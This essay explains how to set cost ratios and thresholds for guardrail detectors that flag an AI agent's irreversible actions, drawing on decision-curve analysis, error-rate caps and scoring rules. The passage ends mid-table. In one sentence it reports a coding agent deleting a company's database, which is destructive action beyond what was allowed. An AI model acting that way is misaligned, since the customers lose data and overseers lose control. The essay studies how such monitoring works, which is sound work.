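The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a planner could clear for farming. The farm's value is certain, but the forest's future value is not. If the planner waits, clearing the forest will be worth 140, while keeping it will be worth 320 if its value turns out to be high and 60 if it turns out to be low. Clearing now removes the chance to choose the better option once the forest's value is known, so the planner should clear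 immediately only if doing so is worth more than both waiting and permanent preservation.

The same comparison works for an agent. Suppose the agent's forecast has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on it gains 10 if it is right and loses 60 if it is wrong. Pausing for a review reduces the payoff by 1 but reveals whether the forecast is right, and the agent then acts only if it is.

| Choice | Error is permanent (loses 60) | Error is repairable (loses 5) |
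|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |
| Pause, then decide | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

A developer who compared only acting with never acting would let the agent act, because 3 is more than 0. Pausing is better still, with a quasi-option value of 8 − 3 = 5. If the error is repairable, acting at once is best. In general, a pause that reveals the truth is worthwhile when the chance of error multiplied by the loss from an error exceeds the loss from pausing. Here that product is 6 for the permanent error and 0.5 for the repairable one.

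Waiting has value only if someone can learn from it. If the review revealed nothing, pausing would be worth 3 − 1 = 2, less than acting at once. The reviewer in this example has to catch at least one error in six for pausing to be worth as much as acting at once. Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes that in climate policy, waiting for better science may avoid wasted spending but allows irreversible warming to continue. An agent that pauses before cancelling a stolen password leaves the thief with access.

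The value of being able to wait and learn, called quasi-option value, varies in size. OECD cites Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that for Costa Rican forests it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation right. OECD also cites Corrigan and colleagues (2008), who surveyed 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake and found that it made up more than 75% of what they would pay. The prospect of learning more later does not always justify more caution now. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees more caution for every kind of information.

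*Metis AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI and claims that standard expected-value methods systematically undervalue keeping options open, because they treat a decision as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of a system that can only act or refuse, but expected-value methods can account for the value of keeping options open if waiting is one of the choices, as it is in the OECD's calculation.

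Flagging an action pauses it, and the score already compares flagging with letting the action run, so adding quasi-option value to the weight of 1,000 would usually count that value twice. The OECD similarly says that quasi-option value isn't an extra component of an environmental asset's total value. The evaluator does need to include uncertainty about how much the lost record will matter. If a company doesn't yet know whether it will need an archive, the permanent loss should be valued as an average over the possibilities, including an unlikely lawsuit in which the archive would be decisive.

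### A finite price or a hard limit?

So far, every loss has had a finite weight, so enough small savings can outweigh any catastrophe. A company that counts one permanently lost record as equal to 1,000 needless reviews would accept losing one more record to avoid 1,001 more needless reviews. Some people would accept that trade for a record but not for a death. For deaths, they may want a far larger weight or a rule that no number of saved reviews can override.

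A very large weight makes flag-all hard to beat. If the weight is W, detector A's total cost is 700 + 3W and flag-all's is 9,800, so A is worse than flag-all once W is above about 3,033. Detector B caught all four irreversible cases in the example, but if it missed 1% of such cases in the long run, flag-all would beat it too once W was above about 215,000. Raising W also lowers the probability of irreversible harm at which a single action should be flagged. At W = 1,000,000, the detector should flag any action with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of irreversible harm, and few actions that change anything are that safe.

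Giving irreversible harm absolute priority has the same effect at any probability above zero. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers moral theories in which some reasons always override others, and describes three ways to apply them under uncertainty. One forbids any action with some chance of violating an overriding rule, which is almost every action. Another applies the rule only when a violation is certain, so it almost never applies.

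The remaining option is to forbid any action whose probability of irreversible harm exceeds some limit, but this leads to contradictions when actions are combined. Suppose the limit is 1%, and an agent wants to delete two files, each with an independent 0.9% chance of being the only copy of a record. Each deletion is permissible, but the chance that at least one destroys a record is about 1.8%, so the pair is forbidden. Huemer's own example is a criminal court, which will eventually punish an innocent person if it convicts on anything less than certainty, even if the evidence in each case was strong enough to convict.

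An infinite cost has similar problems. If destroying a record has infinite cost, an action is acceptable when the chance of destruction is exactly zero and forbidden when it is one in a trillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that infinite values typically violate continuity, the principle that a wrong choice stays wrong if the probabilities change slightly. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory "infinity-obsessed" if it prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any certain finite one. They say it is unclear how much this matters in ordinary situations, but it would matter a great deal for a guardrail, because nobody can show that the chance of permanent harm is exactly zero.

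Some developers assign irreversible harm a finite penalty. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller that chooses among actions such as asking the user for information or committing to an irreversible change. The method penalizes the probability that an irreversible action goes through without the required authorization. The penalty has the same weight for every such action, so deleting a draft counts as much as deleting a database. If the user authorized a deletion because of a wrong forecast, the penalty doesn't apply.

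### Caps on misses or on remaining harm

The main alternative is to limit the rate of the more serious error, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes it as considering only classifiers whose miss rate is within a chosen limit, then picking the one with the fewest false alarms.

Developers have to choose carefully what to cap, as the two detectors show.

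| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, all harmful mispredictions | 20% | 20% |
| Miss rate, irreversible cases only | 75% | 0% |
| Share of unflagged actions that would do harm | 0.41% | 0.45% |
| Average harm per unflagged action, in needless reviews | 0.36 | 0.03 |

With a 25% cap on the overall miss rate, both detectors qualify, and A ranks higher because it raises fewer false alarms. With a 0.43% cap on the share of unflagged actions that would do harm, only A qualifies. Both caps therefore select A, even though it lets three records be destroyed. The cap has to account for severity, either by applying only to irreversible cases or by limiting the average harm.

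*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) caps the share of harmful cases among those the system lets through. It studies small, fast models that answer a yes-or-no question with a score between 0 and 1. The method, Learn Then Test, tries thresholds in an order fixed in advance. It approves a threshold if few enough harmful cases get through to rule out, with reasonable confidence, a true rate above the cap. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the approved one that lets the most cases through. If it approves none, the system always takes the cautious action, such as blocking the input.

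Across six datasets, Learn Then Test exceeded the cap on test data less often than two simpler rules. The first rule sets the threshold equal to the cap, which would work if the scores were perfectly calibrated. It exceeded the cap in 42% of the settings that could be evaluated. The second rule picks a threshold that met the cap on an earlier sample, and it exceeded the cap in 51.7%. Learn Then Test exceeded it in 7.8%, but it approved no threshold in 129 of 282 settings. With the strictest cap, 5%, it approved one in only 10 of 47 settings.

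That cap would be far too loose for the office agent, whose actions are harmful only 2% of the time without any detector. Stricter caps need more data. Messoudi and Mansar's formula requires at least 45 unflagged examples for a cap of 5%, 230 for 1% and 2,302 for 0.1%, even if none of those examples is harmful.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) cap the miss rate instead. Their monitor reads a safety score at every step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take outputs known to be unsafe and find the lowest value that keeps the miss rate, plus a small correction for sample size, within the cap. In tests on mathematical reasoning, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer, the miss rate stayed within the chosen caps. Strict caps led to many false alarms, especially for Claude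 Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems.

When the worst cases are rare, the correction for sample size severely limits how low a cap this method can guarantee. With n unsafe examples and no misses, the lowest cap it can guarantee on average is 1/(n + 1). The running example has four irreversible cases, so the method could guarantee only a 20% cap even for a detector that caught them all. A 1% cap would need 99 such cases.

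Zhang and colleagues also tested a cap on severity-weighted harm among the actions that run directly. On a consequence scale from 0 to 1, with 40,000 simulated runs, the strictest cap their method could certify was 0.014. The actual average harm at that setting was 0.0035, a quarter of the cap, because the safety margin was about 0.010. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives a reason for such margins: a classifier that approaches the ideal capped rule as data accumulate may exceed the cap on a finite sample.

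The meaning of a cap also depends on which actions the percentage is taken from. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, lets a user set a limit such as 1%, described as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions will be harmful on average. But its formula counts harmful actions that run as a share of all proposed actions, including those the guardrail stopped. If only a tenth of proposed actions ran, up to 10% of those could be harmful. At the office agent's 2% prevalence, a detector could miss half of all harmful mispredictions and still meet the limit.

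A cap can apply to a whole run, which prevents an agent from taking many small risks that are each within the limit. *G-CARB* (2026) does this by measuring whether any harm occurred before the guardrail stopped the agent. It counts a repairable error the same as a permanent one, and notes that a developer who wants to credit repairs would need a different measure. Zhang and colleagues tried a run-level budget for expected harm, and the share of runs with a harmful side effect rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of compute. Once a run had used up its budget, the system focused on low-risk actions near the end.

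### Does a cap avoid setting a price?

Those who favor assigning a finite cost to irreversible harm reply that every cap implies such a cost. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows that the rule with the lowest expected cost is a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, set by the cost ratio and the prevalence, as in NIST's evaluations. The best rule under a cap is also a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, but the cap sets it. Each such cut-off therefore gives the same decisions as some cost ratio would. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to solve capped problems by converting them into problems with costs.

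Suppose a company caps the miss rate for irreversible cases at 10%, which rules out detector A and leaves B. With the weights for minor and serious harm fixed, choosing B makes sense only if an irreversible miss counts as much as at least about 163 needless reviews. At that weight, the two detectors score equally. A different pair of detectors would give a different figure for the same cap. A company that caps misses in several departments may therefore accept 50 reviews to save a record in one department and 5,000 in another without noticing.

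Still, people can often agree on a cap when they can't agree on a price. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* gives the example of medical screening, where errors can cause anxiety and pain that are hard to express as a cost. In the running example, one manager might value a destroyed record at 500 reviews and another at 50,000, but both should prefer B to A, so they can agree on a cap that leads to B without settling the price. An auditor can also check whether a cap was met by counting misses, but can't use that count to check whether 1,000 was the right weight.

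Despite these advantages, a cap requires enough irreversible cases for the auditor to count, and on its own it gives no credit for reducing misses below the limit. To reward that improvement, a company can cap misses in the irreversible tier and then use expected cost to choose among the detectors that meet the cap. It should also calculate the price its cap implies, because an implausibly low or high figure, such as 5 or 5 million reviews per record, would be a good reason to change the cap.

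## Who sets the cost ratio, and from what evidence?

A company needs separate evidence of what a miss costs to recognise that a cap implies an implausible value for it. It can ask people, measure the costs, or work backwards from a threshold or review budget already in use. These methods can give very different ratios for the same two errors. People may also disagree about the ratio because those burdened by false alarms are often not the ones harmed by misses.

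### Asking people

The most direct question is how many false alarms someone would accept to catch one more failure. Doctors often answer it by naming the level of risk at which they would act. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) gives the example of patients with chest pain who may need cardiac catheterization, an invasive heart procedure. For a younger, healthier patient, a doctor might go ahead at a 15% risk of coronary artery disease. This implies that missing a case is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as bad as an unnecessary procedure. An older, sicker patient may benefit less and prefer to wait until the risk is 35%, which implies a ratio of about 1.9.

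For the office agent, an evaluator could ask a records manager how many harmless deletions staff should check to stop one that destroys the only copy of a record. The evaluator would need to ask a separate question for each severity tier.

People may accept thousands of false alarms to detect one more case of a serious disease. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked patients and healthcare professionals to choose between two CT scans for bowel cancer. The enhanced scan found one more cancer per 5,000 people screened but raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for the extra cancer, and the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered. Even at that number, 27 of the 72 patients analysed still preferred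 the enhanced scan. The answers also depended on how the choice was presented, as about a third of the participants who at first refused to trade changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed the possible harms.

An evaluator can test such answers by working out what they imply. Participants had heard that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 case in 500, so 4,250 needless colonoscopies would mean eight or nine perforations for one extra cancer found. A ratio that high would also make the standard scan pointless. In 5,000 people, the scan misses 1.5 of 10 cancers and spares about 4,740 healthy people a colonoscopy. If colonoscopy found every cancer, giving everyone a colonoscopy without the scan would be better at any ratio above about 3,160. Some patients might accept that conclusion, but others might revise their answer.

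The answer also depends on how the question is asked. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a survey in which over 60% of respondents accepted a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or roughly 7 false alarms per cancer. Boone and colleagues cite a study in which women accepted 500. People who accept 7 might also accept 500, so the two results are compatible, but an evaluator who treated each figure as the cost ratio would get thresholds of about 13% and 0.2%.

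Questionnaires can cover only a few features at once. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* started with thirteen features of a screening test and kept four, partly to limit the burden on participants. An evaluator can't expect a manager to answer separately for every tool, severity tier and type of backup.

### Measuring costs

A company can instead compare the cost of reviews with its losses in past incidents. Suppose a needless review takes three minutes of staff time and rebuilding a week of overwritten bookings takes 150 minutes. The ratio is 150/3 = 50, which is the weight for serious harm in the running example. If each hold also keeps a colleague waiting three minutes, a false alarm takes six minutes of staff time and the ratio falls to 25.

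*Beyond predictive metrics* describes a hospital version, tested on emergency readmissions at a UCLA medical center. The simulation estimates the savings from the readmissions a healthcare provider prevents, then subtracts the provider's cost, such as wages.

Costs can be measured in health risks instead of money. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the risk of death or severe illness to set a threshold for suspected ovarian cancer. Wynants and colleagues estimate this risk at 95% if doctors miss the cancer, 15% if they detect it, and 5% if they operate on a benign tumour. Detection lowers the risk by 80 percentage points and an unnecessary operation raises it by 5, which gives a ratio of 16 and a threshold of about 6%. This calculation counts a death the same as a blood clot after surgery, so even a ratio built from medical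 data includes a judgement about severity.

Wynants and colleagues caution that reliable cost data are rarely available and may not apply at another place or time. Incident logs contain only the failures that someone noticed, and a new agent may not yet have caused some kinds of failure, such as destroying a record. The logs also tend to show what the company spent, which can be far less than what its customers lost.

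### Working backwards from current practice

A threshold already in use also implies a ratio. For example, a 3% threshold for referring patients with suspected cancer implies a ratio of about 32.

The weakness is that perhaps nobody has weighed the two errors for the case at hand. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* objects that researchers align new algorithms with the 3% threshold even though the harms of investigation and the benefits of treatment differ between patient groups. Researchers also borrow limits from one another. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* used an upper limit of 35% because the original paper used it.

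A guardrail's threshold is even weaker evidence of the cost ratio. It implies a ratio only if the scores are calibrated, and a developer may have chosen it just to limit false alarms, as DreamGuard's developers did. An evaluator who infers the ratio from the current threshold and then uses that ratio to judge the threshold will also always find the threshold correct.

Review capacity implies a cost ratio in a similar way. Suppose reviewers can read 400 of every 10,000 proposed actions and always take the riskiest. If the last action they reach has a 2% chance of doing harm, the implied ratio is 49. If the agent then proposes twice as many actions and the company hires no more reviewers, the last action reviewed might have a 4% chance of harm. The implied ratio would then fall to 24, even though nobody's opinion of the harm had changed.

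Scarce capacity can still be a good reason to raise the cost of a false alarm. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, a false positive delays treatment for someone who needs it. A needless review can delay a necessary one in the same way. But it is clearer to choose the ratio first and apply the capacity limit separately. Singh, Shah and Vickers do this in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* by calculating the net benefit a model can achieve with limited resources. The company can then see how much it loses by having too few reviewers. A ratio inferred from the staffing level would hide that loss.

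### Choosing the range before seeing the results

Wynants and colleagues argue against three "myths", the first of which is that risk groups are more useful than continuous risk estimates. Grouping discards information, and a calibrated estimate lets people apply their own thresholds, although groups can help when staff have to act at once. This is a reason to log a guardrail detector's score as well as its flag, so that someone with a different cost ratio can reassess the case later.

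A statistician cannot calculate the best threshold from the data alone, contrary to the second myth. In the ovarian cancer data, the threshold that minimized the number of errors was 31%, far above the 6% that follows from the estimated harms. At the published error rates, among 1,000 women of whom 410 have cancer, the 31% threshold would miss about 49 cancers and lead to 89 unnecessary operations, while the 6% threshold would miss 8 and lead to 230. At a cost ratio of 16, minimizing errors more than doubles the total cost, from about 361 to 876.

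A threshold can change while the model stays the same, contrary to the third myth, which treats the threshold as part of the model. For preventing cardiovascular disease, one US guideline lowered the accepted threshold in 2013, and a later guideline from another body raised it. Wynants and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model at several thresholds.

*Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* tells researchers to name the decision that the model will inform and specify a limited range of reasonable thresholds before checking whether the model has the highest net benefit across that range. In the 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues, a urologist sets such a range for prostate biopsy by thinking about clear cases. His own threshold is about a 10% risk of cancer, and some colleagues would accept 6% or 7%. He rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of patients get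 an infection from the biopsy and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. His upper limit is 20%, where the paper's decision curve ends. A company could set its own range in the same way, by asking which of an agent's actions everyone would want to review and which nobody would.

Published papers choose the range of cost ratios in different ways. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots a wide range of thresholds but interprets only those from 5% to 30%, a range chosen in advance that corresponds to ratios from 19 down to 2.33. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defines the reasonable range as the interval between the points where the model's curve crosses the two default lines. A model will nearly always look useful over a range chosen this way. Under the same rule, every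 ratio from 1.25 to 240 would count as reasonable for detector A, because A beats flag-all and flag-none there.

### When different people pay for the two errors

The operator of an agent pays the reviewers, but other people may bear much of the harm from a miss. PocketOS chose to run the coding agent that deleted its database, and its customers lost reservations. If an operator counts only the harm to itself, it will set the cost ratio too low to reflect the harm to others.

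Suppose the four records at risk of permanent loss in the running example belong to customers. Each loss costs the operator 100 units in refunds and lost business and costs the customer 900, which adds up to the original weight of 1,000. The operator bears all the other costs.

| Policy | Operator's cost | Customers' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1,000 | 2,700 | 3,700 |
| Detector B | 1,190 | 0 | 1,190 |
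| Flag-none | 3,000 | 3,600 | 6,600 |
| Flag-all | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 |

An operator that looks only at its own column will choose A, which saves it 190 units and costs its customers 2,700.

The parties could use a single ratio that includes everyone's costs, much as health economists calculate costs for society as a whole and not just for the hospital or the patient. Here a single ratio selects B. This gives a clear decision, but the parties have to agree on what a lost record is worth, and the total doesn't show who bears the harm.

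A separate score for each party does show this, but no party's score includes all the costs. In this example, false alarms have zero cost for the customers, so they have no reason to prefer B to flag-all, even though flag-all would give the operator 9,800 needless reviews. In practice, so many reviews would probably delay the customers' work too.

The third option is to use a range wide enough to include every party's ratio. If the operator counts an irreversible miss as 100 and the full loss is 1,000, the range runs from 100 to 1,000. The two detectors swap ranks at about 163, so the parties only have to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 163, rather than on an exact figure. For the bowel scans, patients and professionals could recommend the same test if it was the better one at every ratio from 1,250 to 4,250. But a wide range can also leave the choice open.

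Who sets the ends of the range matters a great deal. Vickers and colleagues argue that patients need not take part directly when researchers set a range for a study, because the researchers can allow for differences in patients' preferences. This argument is less convincing when the range is set by an operator that can save money by choosing a low upper limit. Wynants and colleagues also note that physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients' views, "which ultimately matter more". The people exposed to misses should therefore help set the upper end. A range is the best place to start, because the parties may find that their disagreement doesn't affect which detector they choose. If the detectors' ranking changes within the range, the parties need a single ratio based on everyone's costs.

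### Can a language model supply the ratio?

A developer who asks a language model whether an agent's action is "too risky" lets the model set the cost ratio. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how four open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle a related medical decision. Each model read the records of 768 patients from a public diabetes dataset and classified each patient's risk as HIGH or LOW.

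When the prompt gave no costs, all four models tended to answer HIGH, flagging between 88% and 98% of the patients with diabetes and between 51% and 72% of those without. A developer who replaced one model with another would therefore change the balance between misses and false alarms without deciding to.

Liu and colleagues then stated the costs in the prompt, using 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and three equivalent wordings. The model should shift towards HIGH when misses become more costly and towards LOW when false alarms do. The researchers measured the shift from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. The table shows the percentage of patients for whom the shift was in the right direction when the stated cost of one error rose from 2 to 20 times that of the other. The first figure in each cell is for costlier misses and the second is for costlier false alarms.

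| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.9 / 78.6 | 62.4 / 48.7 | 19.8 / 97.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.4 / 85.8 | 74.1 / 22.1 | 0.3 / 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7 / 6.4 | 93.6 / 15.1 | 77.9 / 17.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.9 / 10.7 | 78.8 / 40.8 | 7.6 / 96.5 |

To pass, a model had to shift the right way for most patients in both tests. Only 2 of the 12 combinations passed, and both used a larger model with the original wording. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the responses were in the right order across all the ratios. The same two combinations did best, with the right order on both sides for 77.7% and 84.8% of patients.

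In most of the failures, a larger number pushed the model in the same direction whichever error it described. With the original wording, Llama-3.1-8B moved towards HIGH even when the larger number applied to false alarms. With paraphrase B, "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards LOW for almost every patient as the number rose, which was the opposite of the intended effect. The result for Llama-3.1-70B is less clear. It narrowly failed with paraphrase A, but its average shifts between ratios of 2 and 10 were in the right direction with both paraphrases.

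Liu and colleagues used the models' internal activations to separate patients with and without diabetes about as well as standard classifiers do, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83. They could also identify from the activations which error the prompt described as worse, though differences in the wording may account for part of this. The models mostly failed to combine these two pieces of information in their answers.

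These results come from one dataset and from 2024 models that gave one-word answers without writing out any reasoning. Newer models may do better. The tests also checked only the direction and order of the shifts, so the two combinations that passed may still have shifted by the wrong amount. A developer who wants a model to apply a cost ratio can repeat the test on the agent's own actions, with several wordings.

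Liu and colleagues tested whether models follow a stated ratio and did not ask them to propose one. A model could suggest who a deletion might harm, but its estimate of the loss cannot replace asking the record's owner. Having the model estimate only the probability of harm is safer. The developer can then calibrate that estimate and have ordinary software apply the threshold, using a ratio that the affected people helped set.

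## How can a single score be reported without hiding the cost ratio?

Several familiar scores average a detector's cost over every possible cost ratio. Each score gives some ratios more weight than others, so an evaluator who uses one is still making a choice about the ratio, but readers can't see it. An evaluator may use such an average to avoid choosing when the people affected can agree only on a range of ratios, such as 100 to 1,000 for a lost record.

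### What the Brier score and log loss assume

These averages are easier to follow with the cost ratio written as a cost proportion, c. This is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a false alarm plus the cost of a miss. It equals 1/(1 + R), the same number as the threshold probability. At c = 0.5 the two errors are equally bad, and as c approaches 0, misses become far worse. Flores and colleagues use the word regret for the expected cost when the two costs add up to 1:

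Regret(c) = c × (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + (1 − c) × prevalence × miss rate

The Brier score is twice the average regret over all values of c from 0 to 1, provided the detector always uses c as its threshold. Take a harmful action with a score of 0.2. The detector misses it at every threshold above 0.2, and each miss costs 1 − c. Averaging these costs over the whole range and doubling the result gives 0.8² = 0.64, which is the action's squared error. A harmless action with the same score causes a false alarm at every threshold up to 0.2, and the same steps give 0.2² = 0.04. (The theorem in the main text of Flores and colleagues' paper omits the doubling, which doesn't affect how detectors rank.)

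Because every c has equal weight, the Brier score gives half its weight to cost ratios below 1, where stopping a harmless action is worse than letting a harmful one run. Ratios above 99 get 1% of the weight. For a detector that answers only 1 or 0, the Brier score equals the error rate, so it has the same fault as accuracy, and flag-none (0.020) beats both detector A (0.024) and detector B (0.094).

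Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to what happened. It spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so ratios from 10 to 100 count as much as ratios from 100 to 1,000. This suits rare, severe harm better, but the range of ratios has no upper or lower limit on the log scale. If a detector gives a harmful action a probability of exactly 0, its log loss is infinite. A and B both have infinite log loss if their answers are treated as probabilities of 1 and 0.

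### Does AUROC have a cost ratio?

AUROC seems to involve no costs at all, since it depends only on how the detector ranks actions. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that it is also an average over cost ratios, with weights that depend on the detector's own scores. For each cost ratio, some threshold gives the lowest expected cost. Suppose an evaluator picks an action at random, uses its score as the threshold, and calculates the regret at the cost ratio for which that threshold is best. Averaged over all actions, the result is:

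Average regret = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUROC)

Detectors with different scores therefore have different weights. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone. The relative harm of the two errors depends on the problem, so it should be the same for every detector in a comparison.

The two invented detectors show the effect. A doesn't flag 96.4% of all actions, and 0.41% of those would do harm. A threshold of 0.41% is best for a cost ratio of 240, so this ratio gets 96.4% of the weight. A flags the other 3.6% of actions, and 44.4% of those would do harm. That corresponds to a ratio of 1.25, which gets 3.6% of the weight. The weighted average of A's regret at these two ratios is 0.0043, which the formula converts to A's AUROC of 0.890. For B, the two ratios are about 222 and 5.6.

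| Cost ratio | Weight in Brier score | Weight in AUROC of A | Weight in AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 9 | 40% | 3.6% | 10.6% |
| 9 to 99 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 99 | 1% | 96.4% | 89.4% |

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every detector. The evaluator chooses a distribution over c, averages the lowest achievable regret over it, divides by the average for a detector that can't separate the classes, and subtracts the result from 1, so that such a detector scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Hand rejected equal weights for all values of c because that would make extreme ratios as likely as moderate ones. His default is the symmetric Beta(2,2) distribution, which is highest where the two errors are equally bad. He calls this choice arbitrary and recommends that researchers who know more about the costs choose their own distribution,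 but still report the default score for comparison.

That default would be a poor choice for the office agent because it puts only about 0.25% of its weight on cost ratios above 33, the average in the running example. With these weights, A's H-measure is 0.245 and B's is 0.033, so B looks almost useless. Anagnostopoulos and Hand recommend a later default, designed for heavily unbalanced data, in the manual for their H-measure software, which also lets users set their own weights.

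Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on assuming that people always choose the best threshold for their costs. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and let the cost proportion vary uniformly and independently of that threshold. The expected loss still falls linearly as AUROC rises, but the weights on cost ratios are now the same for every detector.

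This removes the inconsistency, but it assumes the developer ignores costs when setting the threshold. In one of Flach and colleagues' examples, a classifier ranks five cases perfectly and still has an expected loss of 7/24, because many of the random thresholds are bad. A guardrail's developer can do better by choosing a threshold to suit the harm. On either account, AUROC is a consistent measure of ranking but not a good measure of the cost of a guardrail's errors.

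Flach and colleagues also point out that the H-measure is a variation on an older score, the area under a cost curve. They regard Hand's Beta(2,2) weights as no less arbitrary than uniform ones.

### Cost curves and Brier curves

A cost curve shows the expected cost at each cost ratio, before any averaging across ratios. Drummond and Holte developed the method in *Cost curves* (2006). A later version, which Millard and colleagues describe, plots loss against the cost proportion c.

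Each operating point becomes a straight line. The costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 1. At c = 0 only misses count, so detector A's line starts at 40/10,000 = 0.004. At c = 1 only false alarms count, so the line ends at 200/10,000 = 0.020. Detector B's line runs from 0.004 to 0.090, flag-none's from 0.020 to 0, and flag-all's from 0 to 0.980. A detector with graded scores has one line for each possible threshold. The cost curve follows the lowest line at each c.

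Drummond and Holte's original version puts prevalence on the horizontal axis as well. Flach and colleagues call the combined quantity skew:

Skew = prevalence × miss cost / (prevalence × miss cost + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm cost)

The vertical axis is the expected cost divided by the same denominator. A's line now runs from its false-alarm rate, 0.020, at a skew of 0 to its miss rate, 0.20, at a skew of 1. With a prevalence of 2% and R = 33, the skew is 0.40, A's loss is 0.093 and B's is 0.135. Another office with rarer but more expensive failures might have the same skew and could read its result from the same point. This version is useful when readers expect a prevalence different from the test set's.

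Like NIST's minimum cost, the lowest line is optimistic because it uses the best threshold found after scoring. A Brier curve instead sets the threshold equal to c, as a developer who trusted the detector's probabilities would. Millard and colleagues illustrate both curves with nine cases, three of them positive. At c = 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives one miss and three false alarms. The costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 2, so each error costs 1 here and the loss is 4/9. Raising the threshold to 0.95 gives two misses and no false alarms, for a loss of 2/9, so the Brier curve is twice as high as the cost curve at this point.

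When the costs add up to 2, the area under the Brier curve equals the Brier score, which is about 0.27 for the nine cases. The area under the cost curve is about 0.13. The remaining 0.14 is the loss from poor calibration, which also causes the gap between a decision curve and its upper envelope.

### Why the unit matters when averaging

With costs that add up to 1, the earlier link between net benefit and expected cost becomes:

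Net benefit(c) = prevalence − regret(c) / (1 − c)

At any one threshold, the model with the highest net benefit therefore also has the lowest Brier loss (the height of a Brier curve), as Millard and colleagues prove. Across thresholds, the two measures can rank models differently because the division by 1 − c changes the relative weight of each threshold.

Suppose one detector's regret is 15 units lower than another's at c = 0.1 and 10 units higher at c = 0.5. The first detector therefore has the lower average regret over the two thresholds. Converting to net benefit divides each regret by 1 − c, so the differences become 15/0.9 = 16.7 and 10/0.5 = 20, and the second detector has the better average. If the unit is one needless review, as in the running example, we divide each regret by c instead. The differences are then 150 and 20, and the first detector is much better on average.

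The right unit depends on why the cost ratio is uncertain. Flores and colleagues assume that acting costs the same whether or not it was needed, and that every missed case causes the same loss. These assumptions lead to averaging regret, and they suit a guardrail if the harm is known but the price of a reviewer's time varies. If the price of a review is known but the value of the record is uncertain, as in the running example, the evaluator should average expected cost, measured in reviews. Net benefit assumes instead that a catch is worth the same at every threshold.

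Millard and colleagues find that the assumptions behind both kinds of curve hold only in particular cases. For example, two drugs for osteoporosis have different risk thresholds because one works better but costs more. Averaging net benefit over the two thresholds is right only if the extra benefit and extra expense cancel out, so that a correct decision to treat is worth the same with either drug. They also consider adding statins to a lifestyle programme for preventing heart disease, where Brier loss would have the right weights only if the statins had no additional effect. They advise working out the costs from the situation before combining results across thresholds.

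### Averaging over plausible ratios only

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. Their paper, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compares simulated tests for a disease that affects 20% of patients. Flores and colleagues repeated the simulation and added a Brier score limited to thresholds from 5% to 20%. Four of the eight results are enough to show the difference. Lower Brier scores and higher net benefits are better.

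| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score, 5% to 20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
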